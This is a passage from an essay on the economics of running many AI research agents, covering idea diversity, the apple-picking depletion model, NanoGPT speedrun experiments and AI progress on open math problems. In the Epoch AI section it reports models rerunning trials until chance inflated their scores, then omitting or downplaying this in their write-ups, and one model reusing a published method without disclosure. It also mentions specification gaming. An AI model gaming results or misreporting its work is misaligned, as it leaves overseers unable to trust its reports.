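Restarts also have limits. On the contest problem, the first restart raised the average score by 11.2 percent, the second by 4.8 and the third by 1.7, as expected when a program approaches the best possible score. Fresh copies also have the same weights as the old ones. When Cai and colleagues restarted a stalled run on a shape-packing puzzle, three of the four new copies stayed in the old basin. The fourth moved to a new one and finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for ordinary runs. Both studies ran four agents at a time on tasks with an automatic score, so their conditions differ greatly from those of a laboratory where thousands of copies choose their own problems.

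### How alike the ideas are

Sharing weights may do the most damage when AI researchers choose problems. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model produce 4,000 ideas on each of several topics. Only about 200 per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates.

A small calculation shows what such a pool would mean for copies. Suppose a model has K equally likely ideas on a topic, and n copies each pick one without consulting the others. The expected number of different ideas is:

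different ideas = K · (1 − (1 − 1/K)^n)

The formula for independent attempts applies here too, with 1/K as the chance that a given copy picks a given idea. If K is 200, the first 200 copies come up with 127 different ideas, and 1,000 copies come up with 199, so almost every later copy repeats an earlier idea. In practice some ideas are much more popular than others, so repetition starts earlier and the rare ideas take longer to appear. Giving each copy a different item from a common list would prevent most of the overlap, but it wouldn't add any ideas beyond the original 200.

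Varying the instructions might enlarge the pool of ideas a model draws from. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, asked Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to suggest one research direction to each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and publication titles. The model gave 22 different suggestions. That is a much higher share than 200 out of 4,000, but the trial is too small to show whether varied instructions enlarge the pool, because 24 random draws from a pool of 200 would also produce about 23 different ideas.

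In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues generated several candidate directions for each of 95 researchers, then chose among them with a penalty for resembling directions already chosen for someone else. The similarity between each direction and its closest neighbour fell from 0.663 to 0.608, and the directions suited their researchers almost exactly as well as before. So a coordinator can reduce overlap with little loss of fit when each agent offers more than one idea. Anthropic has tested a simpler kind of coordination by comparing directed agents with undirected ones.

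On a much larger scale, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas with human papers. The ideas came from five language models in five agent frameworks, the software that organises how a model searches the literature and revises its ideas. Each run began with five recent papers from one of 155 research areas and a prompt asking for a novel idea. Tang and Yang converted every idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and averaged the distance between pairs of ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for the human papers, a difference of 7.5 percent. The AI ideas were less spread out in 11 of the 12 scientific fields, with mathematics the exception.

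Using several models helped a little. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap with human papers. Models from different companies evidently have many of the same tendencies, so adding the second model in the blind-spot example would probably raise the ceiling to less than 36 percent.

Four of the five models were small, with between 8 and 35 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was stronger, but its ideas were the most tightly clustered of all, at 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. This result does not suggest that stronger models produce more varied ideas, but it comes from only one model, and stronger ones have since replaced it.

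The measure itself is a bigger worry. Language models write in a uniform style, and ideas that fill in the same template may look closer together than they are. Each AI idea also drew on five papers, and a blend of five papers tends to fall somewhere between them, so the ideas would cluster somewhat even if the model had no bias toward particular ideas. Average distance also doesn't count duplicates, and a widely spread collection could still contain hundreds of identical pairs. Tang and Yang have good evidence that AI ideas cluster, but their figures don't show how many of a laboratory's copies would be repeating somebody else's work.

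In their data, AI ideas were closer to the five starting papers (average distance 0.322) than were later human papers that cited at least one of them (0.410). If what a copy reads first influences its ideas this strongly, a laboratory could make its copies' ideas more varied by giving them different things to read.

Agents' ideas can also become less varied as they work. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, followed agents through 500 rounds of editing programs that train or prompt language models. The agents kept changing different lines of code, but the number of different kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 percent. The researchers call this algorithmic mode collapse. They think the agents started with a strong tendency to adjust the settings that control each training step, and that keeping every edit that raised the score reinforced it. They studied agents one at a time,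 so the result is not direct evidence about parallel copies. Still, copies of one model start with the same tendencies, and a thousand of them would probably concentrate on the same few kinds of change. This is the main reason to expect diversity collapse, in which many agents converge on a few kinds of idea.

The narrowing also made progress look greater than it was. By round 300, the agents' gains on the score they were trying to raise were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as their gains on separate tests. A laboratory that runs many copies and keeps the highest score may therefore overestimate what the extra copies contributed. Favouring neglected kinds of change, rejecting near-repeats and checking progress against a separate test reduced the loss of variety by 69 percent.

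### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, about 10,000 agents working together at OpenAI settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for some 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed in a finite time. The agents took 88 hours to prove that it can, if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

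This is hard to reconcile with a model in which one copy works on each problem and any others duplicate its work. When one problem is worth far more than any other, putting a very large team on it can be the best use of the copies, provided they can find different things to do.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains part of how the company arranged this. OpenAI first divided copies of an unreleased model into groups and assigned them all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, along with some easier problems. Agents could communicate within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove versions of the claim that flows always stay smooth, and others to prove versions of the opposite claim. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used Codex, its coding agent,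 to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received insights from other groups in this way.

Groups that work separately and then pool their results are less likely to all get stuck on the same approach, and they can still build on one another's discoveries. This arrangement resembles the restarts that worked for four agents, but on a far larger scale. Having several groups also reduced the risk of choosing the wrong version of the question, because nobody knew in advance which version the agents could answer.

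Before putting 10,000 agents on this problem, OpenAI had nearly 100 agents spend about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They answered it, which surprised the company. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. In terms of the blind-spot example, the Euler result was strong evidence that the model could solve the problem, which made further attempts much more valuable. A rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems had already given the company some encouragement. The rumour turned out to refer to work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster has since accused OpenAI of adopting their method, which OpenAI denies, as Scientific American reports.

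The agents also had help with the most original step. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built a singular flow from an infinite series of well-behaved layers while most specialists were using computer simulations. Their construction required a force that was not smooth, and the agents finished the work by making it smooth. A large team of similar agents may do particularly well on problems like this, where somebody has already found a promising approach but much difficult work remains.

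OpenAI hasn't said how the 10,000 agents divided the work on Navier–Stokes, whether they had separate roles or how often they repeated one another. It says only that they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours and the Navier–Stokes result up to 880,000, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents, because the second problem was harder and OpenAI switched to a better-trained version of the model along the way. Without a smaller team on the same problem for comparison, no one outside the company can tell whether 1,000 agents would have finished almost as soon.

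## Using up the ideas within an AI system's reach

Even when researchers never repeat one another's work, those who come first use up the easier ideas. The best-known evidence comes from human research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. They estimated that keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen in farming and medicine. Part of the trend may be due to talent dilution, which Ekerdt and Wu found in the American economy as a whole.

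In the idea production function, economists usually assume that depletion depends on how far a technology has advanced, regardless of who made the earlier advances. That simplification works well enough while all the researchers are human. But if AI agents can find only some kinds of improvement, the value of adding more agents depends on which ideas are left as well as how many.

### The apple-picking model

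In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while humans pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree. Cunningham and Shetty work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

The apples are a fixed stock of possible improvements to a technology, such as a program for training language models. Agents can find a share h of these improvements, called their reach. A laboratory spends x_A on agents and x_H on humans, which find improvements at rates r_A and r_H, respectively, per unit of money.

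With humans alone, each unit of spending finds the same fraction of whatever is left, so the share remaining is e^(−r_H·x_H). Agents search in the same way, but only within their reach. Adding up the two parts of the stock gives:

remaining = h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers improvements that both agents and humans can find, and the second covers those that only humans can find. Without humans, agents collect h · (1 − e^(−r_A·x_A)). This has the same form as the formula for copies with a shared blind spot, with money in place of the number of attempts.

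Suppose h is 0.4, r_A is 10 and r_H is 1. Agents then search ten times as fast as humans for the same money, but 60 percent of the improvements are out of their reach. Starting from an untouched stock, each would find:

| Spending | Agents alone | Humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.18 | 33% | 16% |
| 0.51 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 40% | 86% |

A laboratory that can pay for both should begin with agents and switch to humans once the next dollar buys as much from either. The next dollar spent on agents finds r_A times what is left within their reach, and the next dollar spent on humans finds r_H times everything that is left. Setting the two equal gives:

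best agent budget = (1/r_A) · ln(h · (r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h) · r_H))

In the example this is 0.1 · ln 6, or about 0.18. Agents with that budget find 33 percent of all improvements, twice what humans would find for the same money. But a second identical run finds less than 6 percent, because the first has already found five-sixths of the improvements within the agents' reach. Humans given the second budget would find 11 percent.

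The gap is wider at a spending of 0.51, where one agent run finds as much as one human project. A second human project of the same size would raise the total from 40 percent to 64 percent, while a second agent run would add about a quarter of a percentage point. Two agent runs therefore find much less than two human projects, because the first agent has already found nearly everything that the second, equally able agent could find.

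Spending more on agents cannot overcome this limit. Everything the agents can ever find is equivalent to ln(1/(1 − h))/r_H units of human research, which is 0.51 units here.

Running more copies at once only makes the agents reach the limit sooner. In this model agents don't interfere with each other, so twice as many find improvements twice as fast and use up the part of the stock within their reach in half the time. A company that measured progress only during the first few days would conclude that λ was close to 1 and might buy far too many chips. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each new generation of AI models to bring a one-time jump in progress, followed by a return to the human pace. If releases are frequent, the jumps might merge into a smooth curve.

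Agents' results also depend on who worked on the problem before. Agents with a budget of 0.18 find a third of the improvements that humans left, however much humans have already done, because human search removes improvements from both parts of the stock equally. After an earlier agent run, the same budget finds only a twelfth of what remains. Agents will therefore look weak when tested on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

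Cunningham and Shetty's examples of the pattern include an experiment that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran in March 2026. Over about two days, an agent tried some 700 changes to code for training a small language model and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed all of them, but most were adjustments to settings, and he didn't consider them groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of what agents could then add to a well-optimised problem range from about a week to about a month of one professional's work.

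### A contest with a public record

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct test because its contributors have published every improvement. They compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speed-up.

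In April 2026, METR sorted these records by how original they were and where the ideas came from. At first, contributors mostly used techniques that other researchers had already published. The only invention among the first 20 records was Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) that developers of much larger models later adopted. A third of the records since January 2025 were inventions. Ready-made techniques contributed a factor of 6.7 to the total speed-up, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and inventions a factor of 1.6.

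The contributors seem to have used up one kind of idea, the techniques that anyone could copy from a paper or a software library. The rising cost of progress supports this interpretation. In a second study in July, METR estimated that each 1 percent gain cost about $200 of human labour before roughly the 19th record, and about $2,500 afterwards. The early figure is too low because it leaves out the years that other people spent developing the borrowed techniques, but the contributors did run out of ideas they could get with almost no work.

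Surprisingly, as the training time then fell from about three minutes to one and a half, the cost of each further 1 percent gain stayed roughly the same. In the idea production function, a steady cost over a doubling in speed implies a difficulty exponent β of about zero. Original ideas also kept appearing. Record 58 introduced a new way for the model to relate words to one another, and record 62 introduced a new way to store information about pairs of words.

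A steady cost for each 1 percent cut in training time is consistent with the apple-picking model if training time is proportional to the improvements that remain. Each dollar spent on human search then cuts training time by a fixed fraction. A 1 percent cut saves fewer seconds as training gets faster, about 1.8 seconds when training takes three minutes and 0.9 when it takes a minute and a half. But the usual account of depletion concerns percentages, and by that measure there was no sign of it.

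This result is only as reliable as its estimates of human effort, which are rough. METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and produced gains totalling 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. For the other records, METR used a language model to estimate the hours from the code and discussion, then scaled up the estimates to match the interviews. The final estimate was 16 hours per 1 percent, priced at $150 an hour. The language model's estimates for individual records were often far off, so METR could easily have missed a gradual rise in difficulty. For one record, the model estimated about 7 hours when the contributor remembered 40.

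METR also left out background work, such as the roughly 500 hours that one contributor had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. The contributors thought that the remaining ideas were getting scarcer, but that improvements in their own tools and intuition offset this. The formula doesn't separate those improvements from the growing scarcity of ideas. METR doubts that the effort required would stay steady over a wider range.

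On 28 October 2026, three months after METR's July study, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) announced a cut in the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. The method looks up n-grams, which are short sequences of words or word fragments, and uses them to give the model hints. This single idea was a larger improvement than all the others since the beginning of 2025 combined, most of which had cut the time by less than 3 percent each. At 16 hours per 1 percent, reaching 6.7 seconds by small steps would have taken about 2,800 hours, compared with METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for all the human work on the contest up to April 2026.

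By October, dozens of people had worked on the problem for more than two years, with agents joining in, and at least one enormous improvement was still left. METR's steady trend came from a period in which no record after the 19th gained more than 8 percent. Those small gains didn't show how much improvement was left in total, and it would have been a mistake to infer from them that the good ideas were gone. The hints may be of little use for large models, though, which see so much text in training that they probably learn common sequences anyway.

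### Six agents and $10,000 each

METR's July study also tested what agents could add. It started six AI models from record 78, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, including computing costs. METR then estimated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which human labour would have produced the same improvement. In the worked example above, the horizon is 0.51.

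The agents' own scores exaggerated their progress, because some of their best results were luck. METR did at least 40 reruns of every solution reported as an advance. The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared, which left them with a horizon of $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent. Each of these two gains was equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

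At METR's price for human labour, 1.5 percent is worth about $3,750, so the agents were poor value at $10,000. Much of the expense came from the setup, which gave each agent constant access to 32 chips. The agents used them freely, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs. The human contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One of them said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," whereas most of Forethought's interviewees expected the reverse at large AI companies. METR thinks a better setup would make agents cheaper without greatly raising the largest gain they could reach.

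The horizon is sensitive to the price of human labour. If 1 percent costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the main changes made by the two best agents and judged about 70 percent of them fit to include in the contest's code, but found them less original than human contributions and "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions, which were largely permutations of a few settings. He and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in agents that edit programs. A few changes were too closely fitted to the contest's finishing line to be useful elsewhere. But GPT-5.5 also found from its own timing records that loading data was slow, and rewrote that part of the program. The maintainer called this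 the "coolest" of the changes.

These small gains may mean that the agents had used up everything within reach. The apple-picking model predicts small gains for a program that other agents have already improved, and record 78 was such a program. Before METR's test, the contest records listed four contributions credited to AI agents. METR classed all four as shallow or moderate, although randomly chosen human records from the same period would have looked much the same.

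The shape of the returns fits the fixed-reach model less well. If reach were fixed, gains should almost stop once the budget is large enough. For the newer AI models, gains kept growing as budgets rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling adding a roughly similar amount. Returns still diminish steeply, since going from $4,000 to $8,000 adds only about as much as going from $2,000 to $4,000. But the pattern suggests a gradual slowdown, as harder improvements take agents longer to find, rather than a sharp limit on what they can find.

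### Recombining and inventing

Another track of the same contest shows more clearly where agents' ideas come from. Contestants on this track compete to reach the target in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the AI company let two agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, work on it for two weeks. The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs, and Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

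The agents owed much of this to human contestants, whose submissions they could read. The humans kept setting records during the experiment and at one point overtook the agents, which then built on the new methods and retook the lead. Opus's winning recipe relied heavily on a variant of Muon that a human contestant had recently submitted. Opus found the variant only because it had stopped working and Prime Intellect had to restart it, which prompted it to check for new submissions.

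In one round, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents produced many ideas, but none improved on the baseline. So they were good at combining and tuning known methods, but much worse at finding new ones.

The agents gave up on some good ideas. In the first round they tested SOAP, another optimizer, and abandoned it, apparently too early. They didn't always adjust basic settings such as the learning rate before judging a new method. By the last round, both agents' best recipes included SOAP. Opus also said after about 45 hours that it had "every marginal lever exhausted", when its best result was around 3,100 steps. Tan and colleagues' agents had also given up too early.

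Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, describes a larger experiment on the same track. It compared 18 AI models in 153 runs and cut off their access to the internet, so they could no longer copy from the human leaderboard. Each began from a baseline of 3,290 steps, while the human record stood at 2,600. The results for five of the models were:

| AI model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Share of gap to human record closed |
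|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the following week or so. Its returns fell sharply, but again they didn't stop suddenly.

Closing most of the gap to the human record is easier than extending the record. The agents started from a program without the latest human improvements, so more improvements within their reach remained. Their training data may also have included some of the relevant methods. Prime Intellect found that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and that the winning techniques all resembled published ones. The experiment used the best of several runs for most models, and two runs of the same model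 typically ended their first day 54 steps apart, so small differences in the table mean little.

Most of the models had similar ideas, but the strongest models tested them more carefully. Weaker models dropped whole families of methods after one bad result or a crash they had caused themselves. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, removed old changes that no longer helped, and returned to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. Careful testing therefore extends an agent's reach even without new ideas, because some improvements are too small or too dependent on other changes for a careless researcher to detect.

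*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a method for the later stages of training, after a model has learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI compared the results with a method, taken from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper or could search for it.

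Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed down training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from known techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, though they had noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A company that ran many such AI researchers would have to spend much of its effort checking which of their discoveries were real.

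A second part of the test suggests that a lack of original ideas doesn't fully explain the results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training. Astra did best of all by partly rebuilding the published method, without saying so, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. An agent can therefore have an idea within reach, in that it knows the idea, and still be unable to make it work. Because the test used only one paper as its standard, it also can't show how many other inventions these models might have managed.

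### What the model leaves out

The apple-picking model assumes that everyone searches blindly, but humans who know what agents are good at would look elsewhere. In the worked example, after the best agent run, the next dollar of undirected human search finds improvements at a rate of 0.67. If humans search only the 60 percent of the stock that agents can't reach, the rate rises to 1. Agents are therefore worth more to a laboratory that uses them to free its human researchers for harder problems. This doesn't help a laboratory whose researchers are all copies of one model, because none of the copies can reach that 60 percent.

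The fixed stock of ideas is a stronger assumption. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a human discovery can give agents more to do. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, for example, each new human method gave the agents new combinations and settings to try. Changing one part of a training recipe can also make a previously useless change elsewhere worthwhile, as Opus 5 found when it retuned an old setting under a new recipe and set a record of its own. These additions to the stock are small, but they mean that a stall in agents' progress need not be permanent.

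In the model, every improvement is also the same size. Brunborg's single idea outweighed dozens of earlier ones, so the share of improvements agents can find may differ greatly from the share of progress they can produce. If the most valuable ideas are also the hardest to find, agents that can find 40 percent of improvements could produce much less than 40 percent of the possible gain.

AI systems' reach is changing quickly. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in August without internet access, while Opus 4.7 had only got down to 2,930 in May with human submissions to copy from. In a separate contest to train an image classifier quickly on one chip, the online post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* ranks Fable 5 ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but faults it for exploiting the wording of the task.

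In the apple-picking model, an increase in reach is worth more when reach is already high. A reach of 40 percent is worth 0.51 units of human research, 80 percent is worth 1.6, and 95 percent is worth 3.0. Going from 80 to 95 percent adds more than going from 40 to 80, because the improvements that humans would take longest to find are the last ones left. At 100 percent the limit disappears, and a second agent is worth as much as a second human who searches equally fast.

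## How new problems and stronger models renew the supply

The apple-picking model has a fixed stock of improvements and agents with a fixed reach, but in practice both can grow. Solving one problem can produce a method or fact that makes other problems worth attempting, and a more capable AI model can reach more of the existing stock. Either kind of growth could prevent project dilution if it kept pace with the number of copies.

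### Ideas from pairs of ideas

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman treated each new idea as a combination of two old ones, like a plant variety bred by crossing two existing varieties. Thomas Edison, for example, combined thousands of possible filament materials with the rest of his light bulb before finding one that worked. Inventors could then combine the bulb with other things to make desk lamps and spotlights.

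The number of pairs that n ideas offer is:

pairs = n(n − 1)/2

A new idea can pair with every existing one, so each addition to the stock creates more pairs than the one before. An essay on long-run growth, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, works through a case with 100 ideas at the start, in which 1 percent of pairs produce a good new idea. If researchers test every new pair in each round, and fractions of an idea don't count, the numbers grow like this:

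| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million |

Suppose a laboratory has enough copies to test a million pairs per round. In each of the first five rounds, the copies run out of pairs, so additional copies would have nothing to do. From the sixth round on, there are always more pairs than they can test. Doubling the number of copies would then double the number of pairs tested and good ideas found, so λ goes from 0 to 1. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by a shortage of possible ideas than by the capacity to turn them into usable ones.

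A fixed workforce doesn't keep the stock of ideas growing at a steady percentage rate, even when untested pairs remain. A laboratory that tests a million pairs per round finds 10,000 good ideas each time, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. To keep the percentage steady, its workforce has to grow as fast as its stock of ideas.

### Good combinations are rare

The weak point in this example is its assumption that 1 percent of pairs turn out well, however many pairs there are. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) asks what happens if good combinations become ever harder to find. Jones repeats a story about the economist George Akerlof, who supposedly objected at a seminar that most combinations are like chicken ice cream.

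In Jones's model, N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, because each recipe either includes or leaves out each ingredient. Every recipe has a random productivity, and the economy uses only the best one found so far. After K recipes, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. If productivity follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best of K recipes has a productivity of roughly ln K, which is about 0.69 times N:

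| Ingredients | Recipes | Productivity of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7 |
| 20 | 1 million | 14 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 28 |

Jones's main result is that explosive growth in the number of recipes can offset the growing rarity of good ones. If the productivity of recipes follows an exponential distribution, doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes but only doubles the productivity of the best one. The best recipe's productivity therefore grows by 2 percent a year if the number of ingredients does, or by 1 percent a year if productivity follows a normal distribution. If the number of recipes grew by only a steady percentage, the best productivity under an exponential distribution would rise by a fixed amount each year, and its percentage growth would fall towards zero.

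Patent data give the combinatorial view some support. Jones cites research in which the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three-quarters in recent decades. More than 80 percent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. Old ideas evidently remain useful in new combinations long after researchers have exploited them directly.

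But the balance depends on Jones's assumption that researchers need resources only to evaluate ingredients, and then learn the productivity of every recipe without further work. Going from 40 ingredients to 41 adds another 1.1 trillion recipes. If testing each recipe took resources, growth would slow, because no workforce could expand quickly enough to keep up. Even a very large population of copies couldn't test every combination, since 266 ingredients have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

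Researchers can skip most tests only if the combinations they have tried help them predict the rest. Cunningham argues in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that this determines how much AI can speed up innovation. A plant breeder who keeps the best of each crop needs more and faster trials, and greater intelligence hardly helps. Protein folding has a deeper structure, so good predictions can replace a lot of laboratory work. In a field like plant breeding, the thousandth copy of an AI researcher is worth having only if the company also buys the equipment for its experiments.

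Even when evaluation takes no resources, steady growth in Jones's model requires a growing number of researchers, and the growth rate is proportional to λ. New combinations can keep progress going despite depletion, but researchers may still duplicate one another's work.

### Sweeps of the Erdős problems

Mathematics provides the best test of renewal so far, because people have tried successive AI models on public lists of open problems. The best-known list consists of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website and records which are still open.

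AI tools began to contribute in October 2025, at first mostly by finding forgotten solutions in old papers. Such searches account for most of the roughly 100 problems that, according to Scientific American, AI helped reclassify as solved. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people had solved about fifty problems with AI assistance and that about six hundred remained. Almost all of the fifty had attracted practically no earlier work. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with another published result, which is close to Weitzman's account of invention.

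By then the successes had mostly stopped. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem at once, which had yielded minor observations and a few old solutions but nothing new. In another remark, which Cunningham and Shetty quote, Tao credited AI with "knocking off the easiest of the problems". Tao compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres, hopping in the dark among cliffs of unknown height. They had reached the tops of the low cliffs, and Tao thought the models might solve a few more problems after their next big advance.

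Several sweeps since the start of 2026 have a known success rate. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes one from January, in which a team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 Erdős problems with its Gemini model. A separate DeepMind team ran a proof-writing agent on Erdős problems and on conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and reported the results in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems that Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. The largest sweep led to OpenAI's release of 6 October, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer analysed in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

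| Date (2026) | AI system | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | DeepMind agent | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| May | DeepMind agent | 492 sequence conjectures | 44 | 8.9% |
| August or later | GPT-6 Astra | 68 hard Erdős problems | 2 | 3% |
| October | OpenAI model | about 4,000 from across mathematics | 372 | 9% |

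These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the problems and budgets differed and OpenAI's 372 include many partial solutions. The company counts 63 percent as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. But on the Erdős list, at least, the comparison probably understates the improvement, because earlier attempts had already removed easy problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems that Bloom considered hard, while four other systems with the same budget of $300 per problem solved none. Two successes are too few to measure how far Astra was ahead.

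The supply of solvable problems seems to depend more on the underlying model than on the software around it. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that a basic agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it, could repeat their best agent's successes on the Erdős problems, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. The instructions given to the model also matter. Two young enthusiasts who solved several Erdős problems with GPT-5.2 told Quanta Magazine that the model made little headway when told a problem was unsolved, so they had to misleadingly present the problem as easier.

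The number of open problems on Bloom's site has not fallen much. In early August, 652 were open and 565 solved, although in March Tao had spoken of about six hundred left. Over the previous year, the list had grown from nearly 1,000 problems to 1,217. Bloom was adding old questions from Erdős's papers rather than questions created by the recent solutions, so this isn't the kind of renewal Weitzman had in mind.

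### From obscure problems to famous ones

The problems AI systems solved in 2026 became more important over the year, whereas they would have become less important if the systems were using up a fixed supply in order of value. The problems they solved around the start of the year were mostly obscure. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to it. In September, a large team of agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem.

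The October release covered 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics, so OpenAI's model solved at least 18 percent of the top-ranked problems it tried, and at most about 8 percent of the rest. OpenAI may have put more effort into famous problems, and an AI ranking is an imperfect guide to value. Still, the most valuable problems don't appear to have been the hardest for the model to solve.

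The cost of a solution did not clearly rise either. At $300 per attempt, DeepMind's nine solutions from 353 Erdős problems would have cost about $12,000 each. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that OpenAI spent $100 to $1,000 on each of its results. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solved problem cost $1,100 to $11,000. One exception was a major result about prime numbers, which OpenAI obtained outside its standard procedure and probably with far more computing.

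Later in October, OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how sharply waves can focus. The proof, announced in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also implies two other central conjectures in the field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with help from internal Claude models.

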